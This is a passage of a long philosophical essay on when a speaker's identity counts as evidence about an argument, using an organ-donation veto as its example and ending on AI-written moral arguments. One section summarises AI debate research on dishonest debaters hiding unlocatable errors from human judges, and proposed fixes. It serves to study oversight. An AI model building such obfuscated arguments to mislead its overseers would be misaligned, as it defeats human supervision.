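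Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority in practice. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence a lesser authority considered doesn't make up for what that authority may have missed. Judging how strong a step in an argument is may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than from himself. But he has found a minor mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and on that point the algebra outweighs Jaynes's authority.

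### Paths that checking leaves open

The economist Robin Hanson objected in a comment on *Argument Screens Off Authority* that full technical cases, given to people who can understand them, exist in only a few areas. Even there, Hanson wrote, the stated arguments are often a small fraction of what convinced the speaker. The bioethicist may believe that distress is brief because of hundreds of conversations over many years, but cite 30 interviews because a journal can publish them. A fault in the interviews would not discredit the conversations, so the bioethicist's belief would still be evidence. It would be weaker evidence if a friend's opinion had convinced the bioethicist instead.

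Yudkowsky accepted the point but replied that people usually trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate an argument themselves. In 2024 another reader answered that many people now trust it too little. This reader argued that popular cranks often debate better than experts, and that a partial check may miss the single flaw that ruins an argument. Neither side offered much evidence about which mistake is more common, and the answer probably varies by subject, but partial checks carry that risk either way.

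For the donation argument, a more realistic diagram has at least three paths from the source to soundness:

- source → mistakes in steps that the listener checks → soundness
- source → mistakes in steps that the listener cannot check → soundness
- source → counterevidence that the source leaves out → soundness

The speaker's identity affects which claims about the families end up in the argument, though not how upset the families were. Once a step has been checked, the speaker's identity is no longer evidence about that step, but it can still be evidence about the rest of the argument, including the interviews behind Premise 2 and the search behind Premise 4.

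### Checking four premises

Suppose a careful source gets each premise right with probability 0.98 and a careless one with probability 0.85, and that mistakes in different premises are independent. A listener who can't check any of the four premises should be 92% confident (0.98⁴) that they are all true if the source is careful, and 52% confident (0.85⁴) if the source is careless.

The table shows what happens as the listener checks more premises and finds them true. A perfect check makes no mistakes, while a fallible check accepts every true premise but also one false premise in five.

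| Premises checked | Careful source, perfect checks | Careless source, perfect checks | Careful source, fallible checks | Careless source, fallible checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92% | 52% | 92% | 52% |
| 1 | 94% | 61% | 94% | 59% |
| 2 | 96% | 72% | 95% | 67% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% | 97% | 77% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 87% |

With perfect checks, the gap between the two sources shrinks from 40 points to 13 when one premise is left unchecked, and to zero when every premise has been checked. Yudkowsky's equation describes this last case, shown in the bottom row, and a computer-checked proof comes close to it.

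If the listener's checks are fallible, a gap between careful and careless sources always remains. Of 100 premises from careless sources, 15 are false. The listener catches 12 of those and accepts the other 3, so 85 of the 88 premises that pass, or 97%, are true. The chance that four such premises are all true is only 87%. The speaker's identity still makes a difference of 11 percentage points after the listener has checked the whole argument and found nothing wrong.

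The table also assumes that a source is equally likely to be wrong about each premise. But a speaker who expects people to check may take more care over the premises they can check. Suppose a lobbyist gets Premises 1 to 3 right 95% of the time each, but Premise 4, which is harder to check, only 60% of the time. Before checking anything, the listener should be 51% confident in the whole argument, about the same as for the careless source. After perfect checks confirm the first three premises, the listener should be 60% confident in it, not 85%, because those checks reveal little about Premise 4.

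Successful checks can raise trust in an unfamiliar source, though not by much in this example. A listener who thinks the source is equally likely to be careful or careless starts 91.5% confident in Premise 4. If the other three premises check out, the source is 61% likely to be careful, and confidence in Premise 4 rises to about 93%.

The source matters more in longer arguments. If an argument has twenty unchecked premises instead of four, the chance that they are all true is 67% for the careful source and 4% for the careless one.

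### True statements chosen to persuade

A listener can confirm every statement a speaker makes and still end up with the wrong belief, if the speaker chose which true statements to make. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes a coin that lands on one side two thirds of the time and is equally likely to favor heads or tails. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

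| The speaker's rule | Confidence that the coin favors heads |
| --- | --- |
| Report flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they are | 89% |
| Report three heads, picked at random, if there are at least three | 59% |
| Report every head | 6% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, so three heads from a speaker who chose in advance which three flips to report make the odds 8 to 1. A speaker who looks for three heads to report will nearly always find them if the coin favors heads, but will also find them 70% of the time if it favors tails, so the report is weak evidence. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails.

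The advice to switch doors in the Monty Hall puzzle also depends on the host's rule for opening a door. If the host opens one only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay, even though the open door reveals the same empty room.

For the same reason, reading the lobbyist's hand-picked transcripts carefully does not make the lobbyist irrelevant.

Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* compares two people writing about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A curious inquirer studies the signs on the boxes before writing down a conclusion, so the conclusion depends on the signs. A clever arguer works for whichever box's owner pays more, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more.

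That is true of the conclusion but not of the case the arguer makes for it. dkl9 (2023) points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that convincing arguments are hard to make, and that an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one for many false claims. Suppose a lobbyist can make a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A convincing case should then raise a listener's confidence from 50% to 61%. An unconvincing one should lower it to 11%, because the lobbyist fails to make a convincing case for only 5% of true claims but 40% of false ones. A commenter on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* made the same observation, assuming that the arguer knows the facts and is really trying. If someone whose job is to sell the box can point only to odd and inconclusive signs, the box is probably empty.

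Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. People who dislike an argument are usually familiar with the dispute and already know the best points on their own side. They have no reason to think the speaker is hiding more points in their favor, so they should still take the uncomfortable facts into account. Someone who has heard about the family veto only from the lobbyist should be much more suspicious.

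### When a sceptical audience can undo the selection

A suspicious audience can sometimes force a speaker to reveal everything. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the standard argument for this, which economists call unraveling. The firm with the best news publishes it, so the audience concludes that the silent firms have something worse. The firm with the second-best news then does better by publishing too, and so on.

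Suppose five lobbyists, each in a different country, know what share of overruled families in their own country recovered quickly. The shares are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The lobbyist with 90% publishes. The other four average 40%, so the one with 70% gains by publishing, which lowers the average of those still silent to 30%. The one with 50% then publishes, followed by the one with 30%. Listeners can now safely assume that the remaining lobbyist has the worst figure.

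Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a version of this for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. In equilibrium (where neither side could do better by changing its behavior alone), the buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer learns as much as if the salesman had been impartial.

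The result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom says the buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A listener cannot verify this about Premise 4. If the lobbyist publishes 12 transcripts and the listener does not know how many interviews there were, the lobbyist can say there were 12. If the listener knows there were 30, they can assume the other 18 went badly, which gives an honest lobbyist a strong reason to publish those too. So a public list of planned interviews, made before anybody knows what the families will say, can reduce the listener's dependence on the lobbyist more than another dozen transcripts can.

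The audience also needs time to take in the facts. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of them. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no more favorable than the least favorable one reported. This buyer isn't fooled, but learns less than one who could take in everything. Real audiences may not be suspicious enough for either result to hold, since experiments suggest that consumers are often too trusting when sellers leave information out.

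*Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) studies a situation closer to Premise 4, in which a listener can verify each argument but does not know how many exist. The speaker may be honest and reveal all of them, or may be a persuader who wants a particular outcome. An honest speaker would rarely have arguments on only one side, so a persuader has to include some unfavorable ones to look honest. When the listener knows which side a persuader would favor, the listener usually does best to count the arguments for that side and ignore those against it. This is because both kinds of speaker report every favorable argument, but the unfavorable ones they mention don't show how many others are missing.

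This supports Loi's warning that a small concession may be a tactic. Dziuda also finds that persuaders exaggerate more when listeners expect honesty. But all arguments have equal weight in the model, so it does not cover a concession that would defeat the client's case.

A second speaker with the opposite interest can help. Dziuda describes a 1986 result by Milgrom and John Roberts in which two competing experts with exactly opposed preferences reveal all the information between them. Courts rely on something similar, since either the prosecution or the defense has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but he thinks real questions often have more than two sides. In a debate between the transplant lobbyist and an association of bereaved families, the stress on hospital staff might never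 come up.

### Arguments in which the listener finds no flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that people should sometimes give no weight to the fact that they cannot find a flaw in an argument. *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, a review of Fantl's 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes his definition of being open-minded toward an argument. Part of it is a willingness to be significantly persuaded if you spend significant time on the argument, find its steps compelling and cannot locate a flaw, and Fantl thinks people should not always have that willingness.

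Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives his reasoning in three steps.

1. You can sometimes know that a controversial claim is true even though you have met an argument against it, found every step compelling and failed to find the mistake.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it gives you a decisive reason to do. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you should normally not drink from it.
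3. The fact that an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to become more confident in its conclusion.

Someone who knows that a conclusion is false can work out that any argument for it is misleading, and so should disregard the argument. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. People who cannot say what is wrong with his arguments still know that things move, and are right not to doubt it even slightly. Fantl applies this reasoning to disputed subjects too, such as vaccines, global warming and whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy.

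According to Fantl, a lack of expertise can make it easier to keep such knowledge. Bayes' rule supports a version of this claim. Suppose an expert would find the flaw in 95% of unsound arguments of some kind, an amateur would find it in 20%, and neither would ever see a flaw in a sound one. The expert's failure to find a flaw is 1 / 0.05 = 20 times as likely if the argument is sound, and the amateur's is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely. If both initially think the argument is 1% likely to be sound, the expert should raise that to about 17% and the amateur to about 1.2%. The amateur learns almost nothing because they would miss the flaw in 80% of unsound arguments.

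Nathan Ballantyne, another philosopher, objects that an amateur should do what an expert would do and become less confident in their own view. Fantl answers that the amateur may instead assume that an expert could find the mistake. But he accepts that the amateur may no longer know the argument is misleading after learning that an actual expert looked for a flaw and couldn't find one. So for someone who cannot assess the content, experts' assessments of an argument can matter far more than how good it looks.

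In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reaches a similar position without relying on knowledge. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and finding it obviously right, then finding the rebuttals obviously right, and going back and forth for several rounds. Other cranks were nearly as persuasive, and their theories contradicted one another. He concluded that if false arguments on a subject sound as convincing to him as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is not evidence (in Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is 1), and he should keep the opinion he started with.

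Alexander's version is easier to apply than Fantl's because it depends on how well listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones in a subject, which they can estimate partly from their past mistakes. It also applies differently to different parts of the donation argument. A lay listener learns very little from failing to find a fault in the bioethicist's correction for missing families. But the same listener can probably judge the comparison between donation and a bequest, so they don't have the same excuse for ignoring it.

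### Errors that nobody can locate

Expertise does not always solve the problem. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on experiments with debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue before a human judge. People played the debaters and argued about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a wrong answer. Both debaters knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could say where. Each step was probably right, so to the judge the debate looked much like an honest one about a long but correct argument.

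One of their simplified examples uses a very large number that simple tests show is not prime, although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that the large number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But if the debater chooses X well, an opponent who can't factor the number can't reliably tell which claim is false.

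Spot checks don't help much against an argument with only a few wrong steps. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a listener who checks ten at random has a 90% chance of missing it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes some progress since then. One debater writes out the whole argument in steps a human can judge, the other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. This lets an honest debater win efficiently, but the full argument may be far too long to write out. If the debaters instead break the argument into large pieces and expand only the disputed ones, hidden errors become a problem again.

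In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) change the opponent's task. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to assign a probability to each smaller claim, not find the false one. The prover then has to pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort.

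A drawback of the method is that it rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover can count on winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The donation argument is not very stable, since lowering the probability of each premise from 98% to 85% lowers the probability of the whole argument from 92% to 52%. An argument that reached the same conclusion by several independent routes would survive a doubt about any one of them. Human listeners should also be wary of a long chain of imprecise claims, even if every claim looks sound.

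Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give an example of a hidden error. An earlier version of their paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it.

### The charge of dogmatism

An obvious objection to Fantl and Alexander is that their advice suits people who are wrong just as well as people who are right. Someone certain that vaccines are dangerous also thinks they know it, and could use Fantl's reasoning to dismiss every study that contradicts this belief.

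Fantl accepts that people will misuse the principle but denies that this makes it false. A dish without peanuts is safe for somebody with a peanut allergy, and this is true even though a cook who is wrong about the ingredients may kill a guest by relying on it. This is a fair defense of the principle, but it gives the listener little help. Fantl admits that he says little in his book about how to tell when you know something, which is usually what people in a controversy disagree about.

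Fantl's argument also has a problem with timing. It resembles a puzzle that he credits to the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Saul Kripke. If I know that a claim is true, I know that all evidence against it is misleading, so it seems I should resolve now to ignore any future evidence against it. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge, so when it turns up, I may no longer know that the claim is true and may no longer be entitled to ignore the evidence. Fantl can reply that some knowledge survives, as it does with Zeno. But the listener then has to assess how strong the new argument is before deciding whether to disregard it.

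Bayes' rule gives a clearer reason not to ignore such arguments completely. The amateur who started at 1% was right to move only to 1.2% after one apparently flawless argument. But if twenty independent arguments for the same conclusion each had a likelihood ratio of 1.25, together they would multiply the odds by 1.25²⁰, or about 87, and the amateur should end up at 47%. Someone who treats each one as no evidence will stay at 1% however many they hear.

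Whether the arguments are independent depends partly on where they came from. If one lobbyist collected all twenty, or they all cite the same interviews, the amateur should stay much closer to 1%. If they came from researchers who did not know of one another's work and had no stake in the answer, 47% may be about right.

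## Moral arguments and moral testimony

A listener who can't tell how long families' distress lasts has an obvious reason to care who is reporting on it. But Premise 1 of the donation argument, that a registered adult's wish normally binds others, is a moral principle, and many philosophers think there is something wrong with accepting such a principle on another person's word. If they are right, perhaps the speaker's identity should count for less when an argument is moral.

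### Pure and impure deference

Moral deference means adopting a moral belief because someone else holds it, without grasping the reasons for it. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, author of *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), distinguishes two kinds. In a podcast interview, Pierson and Gibert's *Sarah McGrath*, she imagines a history professor who tells students which of the Nazis was morally the worst. The students who write this down accept a moral claim, but only because the professor knows more about the crimes. McGrath calls this *impure* deference. In *pure* deference, the listener knows all the relevant facts the speaker knows, and adopts the speaker's view because the speaker is thought to have better moral judgement.

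Her example of the pure kind is a man who has looked at all the information about factory farming and thinks that eating meat is fine. His wife tells him it is immoral, so he stops, and when people ask why he is a vegetarian, he says that his wife told him eating meat is wrong. This seems odd, but it would not seem odd for him to turn left at a junction because his wife, who has a better sense of direction, told him to.

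Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, divides pure deference further. In derivative deference, a person relies on someone else to work out what their own values imply. For example, someone who believes in both honesty and honouring their parents might ask a priest whether to lie when the parents ask if they were good parents. In foundational deference, which Howell finds the most troubling, the person takes on a value they did not have before.

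Most of the trust that the donation argument requires is impure, since it concerns interviews and registers. But a listener could also defer purely about whether the wish binds, whether mild, brief distress should give way to it, and whether any other consideration outweighs it. A listener defers derivatively if they already care about both the donor's wishes and the family's grief, and ask the bioethicist which matters more. They defer foundationally if they never thought that the wishes of the dead mattered, and now do because the bioethicist says so.

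### The case against moral deference

Philosophers who object to pure moral deference are known as pessimists. Alison Hills, a leading pessimist, set out her view in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). She discusses Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why.

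Hills describes understanding why something is wrong as a set of abilities. People who understand can follow an explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out the conclusion from the reasons, and the reasons from the conclusion, both in the original case and in similar ones. Someone whose only reason for believing that the family veto is wrong is that a bioethicist said so lacks these abilities. They cannot tell whether the same principle applies when a family wants to donate the organs of a person who registered a *refusal*.

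Hills and McGrath also think that deference reduces the moral worth of the actions that follow from it. On this view, an action has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, and someone who has merely been told that it is right does not know those reasons.

Howell thinks a lack of understanding only partly explains what is wrong with relying on moral testimony. He imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Something still seems wrong with relying on it, so the problem can't just be that moral experts are hard to find. The problem isn't always a lack of understanding either. Urkel, one of Howell's characters, has a thorough grasp of moral theory but no moral intuitions, so he looks up the basic judgements and reasons flawlessly from there. Ursula, another character, seems more admirable. She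 is bad at explaining her actions and leaves the theory to others, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

Howell's explanation is that beliefs sustained by deference are largely cut off from a person's character. A generous person gives reliably, feels good about it, and has a sense of when to give. Gary, who looks up every moral question because he doesn't trust his own intuitions, may give just as much. But his giving reflects only a wish to get moral questions right, and the belief he has looked up may never connect with his feelings or habits. Howell finds the fault in the person who needs to defer rather than in the act of deferring, so he does not conclude that Gary should stop looking things up. Small children have to defer, and so should anybody in an emergency.

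### Ordinary moral advice

The optimists reply that people take moral advice all the time and that nobody finds it strange. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) describes a couple planning a wedding. The bride's parents, who are less wealthy than the groom's, have offered a sum that covers less than half the cost. The couple may know that the groom's parents would be happy to pay, but they are unsure whether it would be fair to ask them for more, so they ask a friend whose judgement they trust.

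Sliwa gives two reasons why the friend may be better placed to judge. First, the couple have an interest in the answer, because they will have to pay for whatever their parents don't. Second, the friend may be better at recognizing unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, where people learn to tell which shadows matter by looking at a lot of X-rays. Someone who grew up with many siblings may have had more practice with fairness than an only child. Further reflection won't necessarily help the couple, since they may just talk themselves into the answer they want.

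She then explains the disturbing cases without blaming testimony. In one, Sam sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin an expensive suit to save the child. It is alarming that Sam needs to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do. Eleanor's mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one friend, when an equally sensible friend might have said the opposite. The owner of a possible Monet would make the same mistake by believing one of several experts who disagree about whether it is genuine.

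Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, argues that if relying on testimony about easy moral questions shows ignorance, and relying on it about controversial ones is unreliable, it is not clear when Sliwa thinks people may rely on it. But the couple's question about the wedding falls in between, because they find it hard even though thoughtful people have not divided into camps over it.

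David Enoch makes a different case for deference in *Moral Deference*. Other things being equal, people have a duty to minimize their risk of doing wrong, and sometimes that means deferring to someone with better judgement. Suppose a hospital manager gets questions like the family veto right 70% of the time and a colleague gets them right 90% of the time. If the manager insists on their own judgement, the risk of wronging somebody rises from 10% to 30%. It would be strange to impose that risk on donors and families for the sake of the manager's own moral understanding. Enoch agrees that deference still seems "fishy", and suggests that this is because we want people to respond emotionally to the particular things that make an act wrong, such as a widow's grief, and not just to the fact that it is wrong.

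*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a simpler explanation of why moral deference seems fishy. The standard definition of pure deference requires the two people to have the same information and equally good cognitive abilities. Deferring to an equal is odd in any subject, as when one of two people looking out of the same window asks the other what the weather is like. If this explanation is right, moral deference should seem less odd when the listener has good reason to think the speaker is a better judge.

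Such grounds can exist even if everyone is equally capable of moral knowledge in principle. In *A plea for moral deference*, Gopal Sreenivasan argues that there is nothing wrong with taking good moral advice. He points out that some people have learned more than others. Children defer to their parents because their parents have learned more, and this gap does not close as soon as the children become adults.

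Optimists and pessimists about moral deference are now closer than their names suggest. Fileva, a moderate pessimist, argues that moral deference needs a justification that other deference doesn't. You can let a friend calculate the tip simply because you can't be bothered, but that is a poor reason to let the friend decide whether a war is just. She accepts that moral deference may be justified in many cases.

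Pessimists about moral testimony, such as Howell, don't deny that a reliable person's word can give someone moral knowledge. They object that a listener who relies on that word alone lacks something besides knowledge. So even if the pessimists are right, a speaker's identity can be evidence about a moral claim.

### What changes when the speaker gives reasons

Most of this debate is about bare verdicts, such as "Eating meat is wrong." The donation argument comes with reasons, and a listener who grasps them is no longer deferring to the speaker. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, call this learning by inspiration instead of by deference, and note that it can work even when the speaker is insincere. In their example, a colleague repeats a running joke, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats", and the listener thinks back to her draft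 and realizes that she did make a mistake. Pessimists can therefore welcome the donation argument from anyone, including the lobbyist. If the comparison with a will helps a listener see why a donor's wish should bind, she understands the reason whatever the lobbyist's motives are.

But a listener can also feel that they understand why something is wrong when they don't. Another of Howell's characters, Alastair, is a well-trained ethicist with strong intuitions, who can explain his verdicts and make his opponents look silly. He has made a subtle error, and his verdict is false. Nobody can understand why a thing is wrong if it isn't wrong, so Alastair doesn't understand, though it feels to him exactly as if he does. The listener who finds the comparison with a will compelling could be in the same position. Whether the argument has given them understanding depends on whether it is sound, and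 the speaker's identity can be evidence about that.

Premise 1 compares donation with a will, and the legal part of that comparison is a question for a probate lawyer. In some countries a spouse or child can claim a share of an estate whatever the will says, so wills are less binding than the donation argument implies. Trusting the lawyer about this is impure deference. The listener then has to decide whether this legal point matters to the argument. The law may protect those relatives because they need money to live on, and a family does not need the dead person's kidneys in that way.

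The remaining part is the purely moral question of whether a wish about one's body is enough like a wish about one's property. Listeners can mostly judge this for themselves, but some are more likely than others to notice what the comparison leaves out. Many people would accept it until they heard Zambrano's objection that consent permits an act without obliging anyone to perform it. Philosophers get a lot of practice at spotting such gaps. Someone from a community where relatives wash and watch over the dead may notice a different one, that a family has duties to a body that it doesn't have to a bank account. If the bioethicist has discussed the comparison with both kinds of critic and still defends it, that is some evidence that it holds up. The lobbyist, like the couple planning their wedding, has an interest in finding it convincing.

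Premise 4 mixes the two kinds of trust more thoroughly. A transplant nurse who has heard hundreds of families object may know of more opposing considerations than the bioethicist, but deciding that none of them is *weighty* is a moral judgement. A speaker could search honestly, find the family's duties to the body, and leave them out because they seemed to be superstition. No single speaker is well placed to vouch for this premise, so the listener should want to know whom the speaker consulted.

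### The calibration problem

All this assumes that a listener can tell who has good moral judgement. McGrath thinks this is much harder than telling who is good at forecasting the weather. If an app predicts rain within 30 minutes, anyone can go outside and find out whether it was right, just as Goldman's novice could check a predicted eclipse by waiting for it. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, give different answers to moral questions, there is no comparable way to check who is right, so the listener has to use their own moral judgement.

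Sliwa replies that the demand for an independent check is too strong. We can't check other people's eyesight without using our own senses, or their mathematics without relying on somebody's mathematical reasoning. If the lack of a check made other people's moral judgement suspect, it would make the listener's own judgement equally suspect. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks listeners should trust themselves by default, but it doesn't help a listener choose between two speakers.

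One's own judgement can still be of some use as a yardstick. The table gives illustrative figures for how often a speaker and a listener would agree on yes-or-no moral questions. Except in the last row, it assumes the two make mistakes independently.

| Speaker | Agreement with a listener who is right 60% of the time | Agreement with a listener who is right 80% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 60% of the time | 52% | 56% |
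| Right 90% of the time | 58% | 74% |
| Shares all the listener's opinions | 100% | 100% |

The better speaker agrees with the listener more often, because two people who are both right always agree. So a listener who is only somewhat reliable can still detect someone more reliable. But for the listener who is right 60% of the time, the speakers' rates of agreement differ by just six percentage points, and the listener would need hundreds of questions to be confident of the difference. The bottom row shows a worse problem, which is that a speaker who has all the listener's prejudices agrees with the listener every time.

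Howell suggests a partial way round this. A listener can test speakers on questions the listener is good at, then defer on harder questions to those who do well. But nearly everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, so passing a test that easy is little evidence that a speaker is right about the family veto.

### Substitutes for a moral track record

Accuracy about non-moral facts is the easiest thing to check. If the bioethicist's account of the interviews matches the transcripts, the listener learns that the bioethicist is careful and honest, and can rely more on the factual premises. This accuracy supports Premise 1 much less, because a person can describe a family's grief exactly and still give it the wrong weight. But if a speaker gets the facts wrong, the listener has reason to doubt the moral verdict too, since verdicts based on false facts are right only by luck.

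Listeners can also test a speaker's consistency without knowing any moral truths. If two cases are alike in every way that matters and a speaker gives opposite verdicts on them, at least one verdict is wrong. Suppose a speaker judges 100 such pairs and contradicts themselves on 30. At least 30 of the 200 verdicts are then wrong, so the speaker is right at most 85% of the time. In the donation case, the listener could ask whether families should be able to override a registered refusal. A lobbyist who says that families may overrule a refusal but not a consent is probably guided by the supply of organs rather than the wishes of the dead. The test can expose bad judges but can't confirm good ones. Alastair would pass it, and so would a consistent fanatic. Deciding whether two cases are alike may also take moral judgement.

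That last difficulty disappears when the only difference is something that obviously shouldn't matter, such as the order in which a person reads the cases. In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups on hypothetical moral scenarios. Some of these contrasted killing one person as a means of saving others with killing one as a side effect of saving them. The order of the scenarios affected the philosophers' judgements about as much as it affected those of the comparison groups. It also substantially affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

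This counts against a common reply to psychologists who question moral intuitions. As Rini describes it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, the reply is that ordinary people's mistakes don't discredit philosophers' intuitions, any more than ordinary people's mistakes in physics discredit physicists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's result means that a listener shouldn't assume a career in ethics has made the bioethicist's intuitions stable. Somebody who thinks about wills first may find the donor's wish decisive, while somebody who thinks first about a family washing a body may not. The listener can guard against this by going through the cases in both orders. The result does not show that philosophers are worse judges than other people, or that they are no better at finding flaws in arguments. Judgments about sacrificing one person to save several may also be unusually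 easy to sway.

Agreement among independent judges would be better evidence if there were more of it. McGrath says that if moral theorists had a breakthrough and all came to agree, we might think we could tell who the experts were. At present, philosophers with the same training disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so she rejects Singer's suggestion that knowledge of moral theory, skill in logic, good information and time to think are enough to make someone a moral expert. Agreement counts for less among people with the same training, as with the three bioethicists from one department. It would mean more if a utilitarian, a Kantian and a priest all rejected the family veto, though even they might share the assumptions of their time. McGrath notes that when decent people all around engage in a practice, this is some evidence that it is acceptable, and reformers have had to overcome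 that evidence even when the practice was wrong.

The most promising substitute comes from McGrath's own work. If your past moral disagreements with a friend have usually ended with you adopting the friend's view after more reflection or experience, it may be reasonable to think that the friend is more likely to be right about the issues on which you still disagree. If nine out of ten resolved disagreements ended that way, for example, the friend would have a track record of a sort. That record is better evidence if experience changed your mind than if the friend did, since a merely persuasive friend could have the same record. It also counts for more when a speaker's critics change their minds than when admirers do, because the critics had a motive to resist.

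Pierson and Gibert ask whether this favors utilitarians, who seem to have been early on several issues. McGrath mentions Jeremy Bentham on animals and John Stuart Mill on women. She agrees that it counts in favor of their view, but adds that one would have to compare the records of Kantians and virtue ethicists. One would also have to count the utilitarian proposals that later generations rejected, which people are less likely to remember. The method also assumes that moral opinion tends to improve over time. If opinion changes without improving, being early shows only that someone was good at predicting what others would come to believe.

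None of these substitutes is nearly as good evidence as a weather forecaster's record. Together they can justify modest differences in trust, especially trusting someone less, because inconsistency and bias are easier to detect than good judgement. The bioethicist therefore deserves only a little more credence than a thoughtful stranger on the moral part of Premise 1, and the listener's own examination of the comparison should usually count for more than the testimony of either.

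### Whether there are moral facts to be right about

In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath presents the oddness of pure deference as a problem for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks. She reasons that if there are deep, unobvious moral facts, some people should be better placed than others to discover them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. Since it does seem stranger, perhaps there are no such facts.

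However, she does not think anti-realism explains the oddness. People who already thought of moral claims as like cheering for a baseball team would have reason to find deference odd, but most people argue about abortion as if there were a right answer. Even if anti-realism is true, it can't be what makes deference feel strange to them, because they have never accepted it.

The theories differ on what a speaker's identity could be evidence *of*. For a realist, Premise 1 is true or false regardless of what anyone values, and a speaker with good moral judgement is evidence about which it is, though such a speaker is difficult to find. Some anti-realists are in nearly the same position. Korsgaard holds that moral requirements follow from commitments that every agent must have. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* points out that on this view moral questions have the same answers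 for everyone, so some people could be better than others at working them out.

For a relativist who thinks moral truth depends on each person's own values, the best source on Premise 1 is whoever can best work out what the listener's values imply. That could be an old friend who has never read any ethics. The bioethicist's eminence would give the listener little reason to believe Premise 1 if the bioethicist had different values.

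Emotivism, the crudest anti-realist view, holds that "A registered wish binds others" expresses an attitude, much like a cheer, and is neither true nor false. If so, the donation argument can't be sound in the ordinary sense, and nobody's identity could be evidence that it is. An emotivist listener would still have reason to ask who conducted the interviews, because how long the families' distress lasted is a matter of fact on any of these theories.

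## What it shows that a moral argument came from an AI

The listener's third copy of the donation argument came from an AI system that somebody had asked for a persuasive case. That fact can help the listener decide how far to trust the argument, but only because it is information about how the text was produced, and "an AI wrote it" describes that process poorly. A campaigner may have typed "write the strongest case against the family veto," while a student may have asked whether families should have a veto, without hinting at an answer. Both could have received the same four premises, and "an AI wrote it" would be true of both texts, but the student's text would be much better evidence that the argument is sound.

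### Three ways to get the same argument

Suppose a listener is 50% confident that hospitals should abolish the veto, and a human author would come up with an argument this good with probability 0.6 if the conclusion is true and 0.2 if it is false. These figures are illustrative, but the second probability is lower because good cases for false conclusions are harder to build, and some people who try will give up or change their minds. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, so the argument's existence should raise the listener's confidence to 75%.

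The campaigner's AI system would write an equally good argument with probability 0.95 if the conclusion is true and 0.90 if it is false, since it can nearly always find a plausible one. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.06, which raises confidence only from 50% to 51%. The student's system chooses a side itself, is right 80% of the time, and writes a good case for whichever side it chose. It would therefore argue for abolition with probability 0.8 if abolition is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. That ratio is 4, which raises confidence from 50% to 80%.

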